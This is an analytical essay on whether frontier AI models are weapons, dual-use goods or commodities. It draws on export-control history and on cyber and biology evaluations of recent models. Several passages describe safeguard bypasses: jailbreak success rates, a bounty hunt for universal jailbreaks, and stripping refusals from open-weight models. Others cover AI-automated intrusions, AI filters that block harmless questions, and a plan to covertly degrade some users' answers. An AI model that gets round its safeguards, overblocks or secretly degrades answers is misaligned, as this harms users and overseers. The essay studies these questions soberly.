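# Advanced AI as a weapon or as property for sale, and who controls its access and price

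## What a frontier model is and the ways of holding one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can reason, write text and code, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build these models and sell access to them. The same models can find software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and some can help with virus research that a weapons maker would also need. Governments have therefore begun to restrict some of them as they restrict arms. Who can control a model depends a good deal on what it physically consists of and what a customer receives.

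### From training to tokens

A frontier model is a network of simple processing units, joined in layers, that its developer trains on examples rather than writing line by line. The strength of each connection between units is a number, and when the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts those numbers a little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over a hundred experts, divides the work into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen material and rewards the answers it prefers, until the raw model has become a usable assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch now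 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then a terabyte, so its holder needs five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and somewhat more to get answers out. Serving millions of customers takes many more chips, and the newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need extra computing power for each question. Even so, the file matters so much because someone with a copy and a handful of chips can use a model that took a hundred thousand chips to train, without having paid for the training.

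Most users have access to the model without having the file. They send a request over the internet, the seller's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. Individuals do this through an app, while companies mostly use an API, an interface through which their own programs send the requests. The seller measures usage in tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word, and charges separately for input and output tokens.

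### Safeguards, and where they sit

A developer can keep a model from helping with certain requests in two ways. It can train the model to refuse, which makes the refusal part of the weights, or it can add filters that read the requests and answers and block some of them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which is the finished product in which a developer combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software. Filters are therefore part of the system and are not in the file that contains the model's weights.

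A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and sell only access, which makes it closed. The developer of an open-weight model may still disclose nothing about its training data. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals trained into it but none of the developer's filters, and can train the refusals away, so whoever runs the model decides, in effect, whether to keep its safeguards. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, a paper from a European think tank, removing the refusals takes little skill or money, and thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models are already available on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

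Safeguards work better on a closed model, but attackers can still get past them. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update to the same series, found that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Newer filters seem harder to bypass, but they also block harmless questions, and the more cautiously a developer tunes a filter, the more of these it blocks.

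### One model under two names

Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable to the general public and as Claude Mythos to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's launch post of June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the September versions, more precisely describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the claim for the November pair.

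If Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the differences between them lie outside the weights file. Most of the difference comes from what Anthropic calls classifiers, separate AI systems that watch the traffic and stop the main model from answering when they detect a risky request. In the June version they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests in Fable's place, and the user got a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications now send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions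 to the newer Opus 5.

Outside these subjects, the two products are nearly indistinguishable. Anthropic reported in June that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic paper, reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific computing work. The products differed sharply on offensive hacking, at least in June. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block outright, Fable made no progress on the test tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get round the safeguards. In other tests where people did try, an external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such tricks out, and aims to make them slow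 and costly.

All these figures come from the seller. Press accounts such as *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) repeat the seller's statement that the two are one model. There is no particular reason to doubt the statement, but outsiders can compare only how the two behave, not their files.

It is less clear how free of safeguards Mythos is. Anthropic's September document describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The milder description better fits what customers get. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which suggests that the refusals in its weights are intact. The plan in June was also to lift safeguards by subject. Cyberdefenders would get the model without the cyber filters, while biologists would get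 it without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. Anthropic does have a version with no safeguards, which it calls "helpful-only", among those that exist during training and that it uses in tests.

The difference between Fable and Mythos exists only while Anthropic runs the model on its own terms. If the weights were stolen or leaked, whoever obtained them would have a model at least as unrestricted as Mythos.

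### Four ways of holding a model

The owner of the weights is usually the developer that trained them. Anthropic, for example, can run its model for its own purposes, retrain it, remove its safeguards, sell access, cut off any customer, publish the file or delete it. It cannot recall a file that it has published or that someone has stolen. A thief takes a copy, so the owner still has the model but can no longer keep others from having the same capability. A state can forbid the owner to sell access without taking the file. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended both Fable and Mythos on a directive from the US government.

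Someone who holds a copy of the weights, usually by downloading an open-weight model, can do almost everything the owner can. She can run the model offline on her own machines, where nobody else sees her requests. She can also train it on her own data, remove its refusals and pass the result on. The developer may sue if she breaks a licence attached to the weights, but it cannot switch off her copy. A state can't either, though it can seize machines or punish the people it manages to find. She doesn't get the next version unless the developer publishes that too, and she usually lacks access to the best capability. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

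A customer who buys access with safeguards, such as a user of Fable, can ask questions and build products on the answers, but cannot inspect the model, copy it, or keep it running if the seller withdraws it. More often, the seller restricts only part of that access, by withholding particular answers or changing their quality. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how Anthropic at first planned to degrade its answers, without telling users, when requests seemed aimed at building a rival frontier model. Researchers protested that they could no longer trust their measurements. The announcement came on a Tuesday, and by late Wednesday the company had promised to make the downgrade visible. The protest worked, but outsiders had no way to block the plan themselves, and they could not easily have noticed it if Anthropic had not disclosed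 it.

The seller also sets the other conditions of use. With the June launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect misuse. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* noted that paying users of earlier models could opt out of such storage, and that regulated industries need to. Anthropic has since made exceptions for some customers. This kind of retention doesn't affect people who run a downloaded copy of a model, because their traffic doesn't go through the seller.

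The last way is to buy access with some safeguards removed, as a vetted user of Mythos does. She can do more with the model than the Fable customer can, but she depends on the seller just as much. She must also pass verification, which the seller can refuse her. This arrangement is called a trusted-access programme. Anthropic vets users in advance because it can close an account later but cannot take back an answer the model has already given, such as a working attack on a piece of software.

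A buyer of access can copy part of a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Fable has a classifier for distillation for this reason. This blurs the line between buying access and holding a copy, and so does cloud hosting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2 on their platforms, and Anthropic lists one of the Google services as "Google managed". Such a host may well have the model file on its machines but hold it only under the terms of a contract.

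### Five decisions and three parties

People who say that a company or a government "controls" a model may mean that it decides whether to release the model, who may use it, what they may use it for, what price they pay, or whether others may copy it.

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show that these ways of holding a model can be separated. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to a limited group of defenders and makers of critical software. Two months later, it released a model as capable, Fable, to the public. Any eligible customer may buy Fable, but not to write attack code. A biologist may get more access by having the biology filters turned off, but her cyber filters stay on. Price does not determine who gets access or for what purpose, because Fable and Mythos cost the same per token. Anthropic also forbids all customers, vetted or not, from copying the models.

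A developer that publishes a model's weights both releases the model and lets others copy it, and so gives up most of its control over who uses the model, for what purpose, and at what price. Anyone with suitable machines can then offer the model to anyone, for any use, at whatever price buyers will pay. A state that bars sales to foreigners decides who may use a model, but may leave the price entirely to the seller.

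Developers, states and buyers contend for these decisions. Developers hold the weights and move first in nearly every case. States can forbid, license or compel, and they also buy. Buyers look like the weakest of the three because each can only accept the terms or leave, but the option to leave gives them some influence. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* gives no figures for lost customers but reports that Joseph Perla, a company founder, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because the safeguards kept interrupting them. In the September versions, Anthropic cut those interventions by 85% for medical and biology questions and by roughly 60% for some users' cybersecurity work.

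Is a frontier model a weapon, an ordinary product, or partly each, in law, in economics and in fact? Which of the three parties decides whether to release it, who may use it, for what purpose and at what price, and whether anyone may copy it?

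## What makes a technology a weapon, a dual-use item or a commodity

A thing can be both a weapon and a commodity. Ordinary explosives come close, since they destroy things and buyers do not much mind who makes them. The categories can overlap because whether something is a munition depends on a government list, while whether it is a commodity depends on how it sells. People who call an AI model a weapon and people who call it a product may therefore both be right.

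### Six overlapping terms

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of arms control, defines a weapon as an object used to injure an enemy's personnel or damage its equipment. The definition includes tools for attacking computer networks. It excludes things that only make weapons work better, such as electricity or stealth, and things that can be parts of weapons but not weapons themselves, such as microprocessors. Under this definition, a program that wrecks a power station's computers is a weapon, but the laptop used to write it is not.

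A munition is an item that a state has put on its list of military goods. This legal status may not match what the item does. The United States, for example, once listed a great deal of software that could not hurt anyone. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List and licenses the export of items on it. The Commerce Department oversees most other exports.

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, also counts uses in the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, expressly includes software and technology. Vaynman and Volpe accept that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. In practice, officials rely on lists that identify items by technical specification. They also have "catch-all" rules, which can bring an unlisted item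 under control because of what the buyer plans to do with it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that these rules require an American exporter to get a licence for any item that it knows will help someone make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has uses across the economy and keeps getting better and cheaper. The steam engine and the digital computer are the usual examples. Such a technology is almost always dual-use, but many dual-use items are not general-purpose. A long-range rocket, for example, can carry a warhead or a satellite but has few other uses.

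A strategic asset is something a state's power depends on so heavily that the state wants to secure its own supply or cut off a rival's. It need not have a military use of its own; grain, for example, becomes strategic in a blockade.

"Commodity" means different things in American export law and in economics. Export law, according to BIS, defines a commodity as any article, material or supply except technology and software. Economists use the word for a good that is the same whoever produces it, and The IT Law Wiki gives petroleum, milk and copper as examples. A one-of-a-kind telescope is therefore a commodity under export law but not in economics. Software can be a commodity only in the economists' sense, when buyers cannot tell different sellers' versions apart. From here on, the word has the economists' meaning.

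*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that AI models have already become commodities in this sense, because open-weight models have caught up with closed ones for most tasks and the cost of running them is approaching zero. Grogan may well be right about routine work, but the claim seems too strong for the most capable models, since even a lag of some months matters to a buyer who needs the newest abilities. Grogan also thinks that governments are bringing AI under their authority as a strategic technology. This is compatible with AI being a commodity. Oil is both a commodity and a strategic asset, because states worry about its supply but do not care which producer it comes from.

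### Four tests

The most natural test for a weapon is what its makers designed it for, and American law long used that test. Under the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992), officials asked mainly whether an item was "inherently military in character". The later Code of Federal Regulations (1999) required that the item be designed or adapted for a military application. It also had to have no predominant civil uses and no civilian equivalent of the same performance, unless its military or intelligence value made control necessary.

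eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* reproduces the rule in force in June 2026. That rule requires officials to treat an unlisted article as a munition if it gives a critical military or intelligence advantage that warrants control, and they don't have to show that anyone designed it for an army. A product built for civilians could therefore, in principle, become a munition if it is good enough at something a military needs. The rule has exceptions, notably for items that officials have already assigned to another department.

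Design still affects how dual-use items are classified. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that officials may control unlisted software if someone "specially designed or modified" it for making or using a listed item. Basic machine-learning algorithms are too general to be tied to a particular item. A model is easier to classify if it was trained on data that an arms maker collected and labelled for one purpose, because the choice of data shows what the model is for. Training on a large part of the internet gives very little indication of a model's purpose.

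A government can also look at the share of civilian use, as American officials did in 1992 when they considered whether an item's applications were predominantly military. For an AI model, it is not obvious what to count. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 requests concern homework and office work, and the last one helps somebody shut down a hospital. The model is overwhelmingly civilian by number of requests, which is a good reason to expect a ban to be expensive, but that share is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

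Then there is the question of whether an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability. They look at four attributes:

- physical features, such as the heavy guns and armour that a warship has and a cargo ship lacks;
- the path of development, meaning whether the military version needs different equipment and methods;
- the pattern of deployment, such as where the owner keeps the thing and how it is operated;
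- the speed with which an owner could convert the civilian version into a military one.

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. American analysts could now tell them apart without inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. In the same decade, military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

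Vaynman and Volpe add another variable, integration, which is how widely armies and civilians use a technology. If a technology is used widely, an inspector checking on one weapon sees many other secrets. They therefore expect arms control to be hardest when a technology is widely integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. Some of this support is weaker than it looks. For instance, they count the absence of any treaty limiting motor vehicles as strong support, but states may never have wanted one. The theory is also about agreements between rivals. A government that restricts its own companies does not need to admit foreign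 inspectors, which mostly removes the secrecy problem, but the government still has to tell military from civilian uses.

Finally, a state has to ask whether it can deny the technology to others. A related provision in the eCFR requires American officials who assess an item's military advantage to consider both its performance and other nations' controls on such items. This is presumably because a ban does little if the buyer can go to another country, and it costs the home producer a sale. Denial is easier when the technology needs a scarce material or a huge plant, and harder when it can be sent as a file. SIPRI points out that authorities can hardly see transfers of software and models, and have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics to prove that one took place. Some exporters may not know that they are exporting.

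These tests can give different results. A technology's design and its share of civilian use help a government decide how it would like to classify the technology, but the classification has little effect if officials can neither recognise the forbidden use nor stop the technology from spreading.

### AI as an enabler

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI is an enabler, not a weapon. Missiles and bullets are designed to damage a target. He compared AI instead to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are used in tanks and in much else. One of his examples is image recognition, which is the same basic task whether people are sorting holiday photographs or Project Maven, a US military programme, is analysing drone video.

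Horowitz concluded from this that if companies lead the research and the military versions stay close to the commercial ones, AI should spread quickly, and whoever gets it first should not keep the advantage for long. Stealth technology, by contrast, has a fundamentally military purpose and is harder to imitate. He also took seriously the possibility that AI would spread more slowly, either because the most important military uses might come from secret defence research or because the necessary computing power might become too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. The present cost of training a leading model gives some support to the second reason.

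His argument was about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Frontier models do many tasks, which makes the comparison with electricity more apt. But the comparison is weaker when a model helps with an attack, because electricity runs the attacker's computer without finding the flaw in the victim's software. A model that supplies a working attack on request seems to be more than an enabler, at least on that occasion.

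Vaynman and Volpe reach a gloomier conclusion from much the same premise. They place AI in the dead zone because they expect armies and companies to use it everywhere, and they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose deep in the code. This is an extrapolation, since their 29 cases exclude enabling technologies. They suggest that states restrict what others do with AI instead of who has it, but they admit that a state could then respond only after the damage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a University of Pennsylvania institute, also finds traditional arms control a poor fit for more general AI. Among other things, it proposes an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, such a cartel would have great trouble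 telling the two apart.

Calling something an enabler doesn't determine how strictly a state should control it. Enriched uranium enables power stations, submarines and bombs, and few goods are more tightly controlled.

### Nuclear fission: from state monopoly to licensed power

The United States developed fission during the Second World War to make bombs. In 1945 it had hardly any civilian use, though many people expected nuclear power stations. But a power programme and a bomb programme look alike through most of their development. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, the plant that enriches fuel for a reactor can also enrich uranium for a bomb. They quote the view in a 1957 CIA report that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

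In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch took much of this from a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers had concluded that inspectors alone could not police plants that nations owned. International ownership would make the inspectors' job much easier, because any nation with its own enrichment plant would be in violation, and nobody would need to prove what the plant was for.

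The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and would not give up the veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further.

Meanwhile, Congress set up domestic controls similar to those Baruch wanted internationally. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission, also called the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country and almost all the plants that produced it. The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material. It made information on these subjects, including power generation, secret by default, and barred the exchange of industrial know-how with other countries, including allies, until effective international safeguards existed.

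Despite this policy, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. Secrecy was now less useful, while American companies were interested in building reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to offer civilian nuclear technology to friendly countries. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies build, own and run reactors under licence, and let the government cooperate with other countries by agreement. Weapons remained a state monopoly. The government also continued to own the fuel, which it leased to the companies, until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964.

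Between 1946 and 1954, the expected value of civilian nuclear power rose, and the state lost the monopoly that had made secrecy worthwhile. Reactors were no easier to distinguish from the early stages of a bomb programme, but the state could let companies take part because it still controlled the nuclear material.

The international system later came to focus on the material too. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but could still produce fissile material if the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect their facilities. Vaynman and Volpe think that states tolerated such intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from a state's other technology. An inspector in a reactor hall learns almost nothing about the host's tanks, for example. West German officials worried in 1967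 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. Other scholars give more weight to the superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb and their willingness to coerce smaller states. The two explanations are compatible, since the superpowers' interest in inspections would have achieved little if other states had refused to tolerate them.

### Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

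Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and in 1992 the State Department still listed it under "auxiliary military equipment". The entry covered nearly any software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for cash machines, pay television, copy protection and software that only checks whether a message is authentic. This was hard to reconcile with the department's own test of whether an item was inherently military. An encryption program for a law firm is not, but the entry covered it because it could keep secrets. Officials evidently knew about civilian uses and exempted them one by one, which could work only while there were few of them.

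In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department about publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence. Its definition of exporting included publishing on the internet and disclosing technical data to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Bernstein sued in 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

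In November 1996, President Clinton transferred control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department by executive order, except for products designed specifically for military use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security still makes that distinction. The transfer changed encryption's classification more than the rules, because exporters of strong encryption still generally needed a licence. The order justified controlling the software because of what it does, regardless of any ideas it might express. It also set aside the usual allowance for goods already available from other countries. The Commerce Department exempted source code printed in a book, but not the same code on a disk.

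Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and won in 1997 and again on appeal in May 1999, by two judges to one. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before that panel ruled, the government relaxed the rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. *Bernstein* therefore did not set a binding precedent for a right to publish code.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after notifying the government. The department kept restrictions on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Much of the relaxation took the form of a licence exception, which permits exports, under stated conditions, that would otherwise need a licence. Encryption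 remained a dual-use item, but companies could mostly sell it as ordinary software.

Several things pushed in this direction, and their relative importance is hard to judge. Shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online, so the civilian share of its use grew enormously. Foreign programmers could write encryption as well as Americans could, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. The litigation probably mattered most for published source code. As with fission, nobody had found a way to tell military use from civilian use, but encryption required no scarce material that the state could keep controlling after it gave up control of the rest.

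### Counting uranium and copying files

A frontier model's weights are harder to track than plutonium because they can be copied. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes about eight kilograms of plutonium to be enough for a bomb, and if someone diverts some from a plant to a bomb factory, inspectors can find the shortfall by weighing what remains. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original intact, so neither its owner nor a government can establish how many copies exist by examining the original.

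Training chips are more like nuclear material, since a state can count them and monitor the buildings that house them. But a thief who has the trained model's file needs only a small fraction of those chips to use it. The theft can also leave the original file in place, as if someone could steal enriched uranium without removing any from the plant.

Advanced AI resembles encryption in how easily it can be copied, but it is harder to invent independently. A competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas nobody can write down a trillion weights from a description of a model. A rival has to train its own model, steal the weights or imitate the original model's answers. A developer that guards its weights can therefore deny others the capability for a while, which the United States could hardly do with encryption by the late 1990s. If the developer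 publishes the weights, the situation is much closer to that of encryption in 2000, and the remaining obstacle is the cost of the computers.

Models have particularly low distinguishability. An inspector could not tell Fable from Mythos by examining the files behind them, and converting one product into the other requires only changing the filters. Unlike a nuclear inspector, the seller of a closed model can see individual requests. This helps when somebody plainly asks for a weapon, but much less when somebody asks for the flaws in a web browser, because a person who wants to repair the browser and a person who wants to break into it can send the same request.

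## Whether today's frontier models count as weapons

The case for handling a frontier model as a weapon has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model gives its holder a means of serious harm.
2. The holder could not get that means as easily elsewhere.
3. Safeguards cannot separate harmful use from ordinary use.
4. States can deny the model to their adversaries.
5. Therefore states should decide who has it.

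The argument needs all four premises. A kitchen knife can do serious harm, but one shop's refusal to sell it achieves little if the next shop will. If safeguards worked perfectly, a state could require them and let the company sell to anyone. And if adversaries can copy the model anyway, a restriction mostly hurts the seller. Even someone who accepts all four might want developers or an international body to decide, so the argument also assumes that states would choose better than either.

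Whether states can deny a model to adversaries depends on how well its developer can keep others from copying it. The other three premises are about what models do for their users, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on that.

### Attacks on computer networks

The strongest evidence of harm concerns computer attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first Mythos model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts in April 2026, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

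This was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the machinery.

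By May AISI had a later version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives these results and an estimate of the pace. In February the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert needs, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain for long tasks because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those.

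AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two such models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

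These results also have limits. As Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The set-up mistake matters a good deal for judging whether a model can break into a company from the internet, but less for judging what it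 could do after a careless employee has let someone in.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the ARTEX attacks

OpenAI drew a stronger conclusion about GPT-6 Astra from its own tests. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

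Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious ones that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

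The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class. Irregular also found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's example of a browser attack, one of the browser's main protections was turned off, while OpenAI describes an attack that got past such a protection.

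OpenAI sets the rating itself, and a frightening rating also works as advertising. But this rating came with delays to parts of Astra's development and release, which is some reason to take it seriously.

People are already using weaker models to do damage. ARTEX, an open-source program released in August 2026, uses a language model to automate intrusions. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that criminals and states have used it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. Some intrusions went from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI warned that attackers need very little expertise. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* lists some of the damage, including the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.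 This harm is serious, but far from what people usually fear from weapons.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biology is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks were modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

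The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference wasn't significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

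The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models are also more than a year old now, and someone with biological training might know better what to ask and when to distrust the answer. On the other hand, the trial left out some obstacles that a real weapons maker would face, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

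The trial shows that high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to what a novice can do at a laboratory bench. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Since everyone had the internet, the trial measured only what the models added to information anyone can already find, which is what matters for the second premise. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices only modest extra help, but we can't be confident that this still holds for the models of December 2026.

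### Small models on the battlefield

One objection is that this testing concerns the wrong systems. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. The paper points out that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a program to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. If such a program lets a drone costing thousands of dollars destroy equipment costing millions, it could affect a war more than a far larger general-purpose model would.

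Gupta and Reddie seem right that computing power is a poor measure of military danger. A state that restricts only the largest models will miss many of the systems that armies use to find and hit targets. But this does not show that the largest models are harmless. A targeting program needs a drone and explosives to do damage, whereas a model that attacks computers needs little more than a connection to them.

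Gupta and Reddie's own definition of a weaponised AI system seems to include Astra. It covers any system that someone intentionally uses for harm, or that has an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. One of their examples of such a capability is generating attacks on previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI reports that Astra has done. They want states to judge systems by tests of this kind instead of by size. They published in January 2026, before any of the AISI results above.

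The definition may be too broad, because it also covers AI that gives one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, with logistics and intelligence analysis given as possible cases. Almost anything can help an army, so Vaynman and Volpe's narrower definition is probably more useful to an official deciding what to license. But it still covers tools for attacking computer networks, so there is a good case that Astra without its safeguards meets it too.

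### What an attacker could get elsewhere

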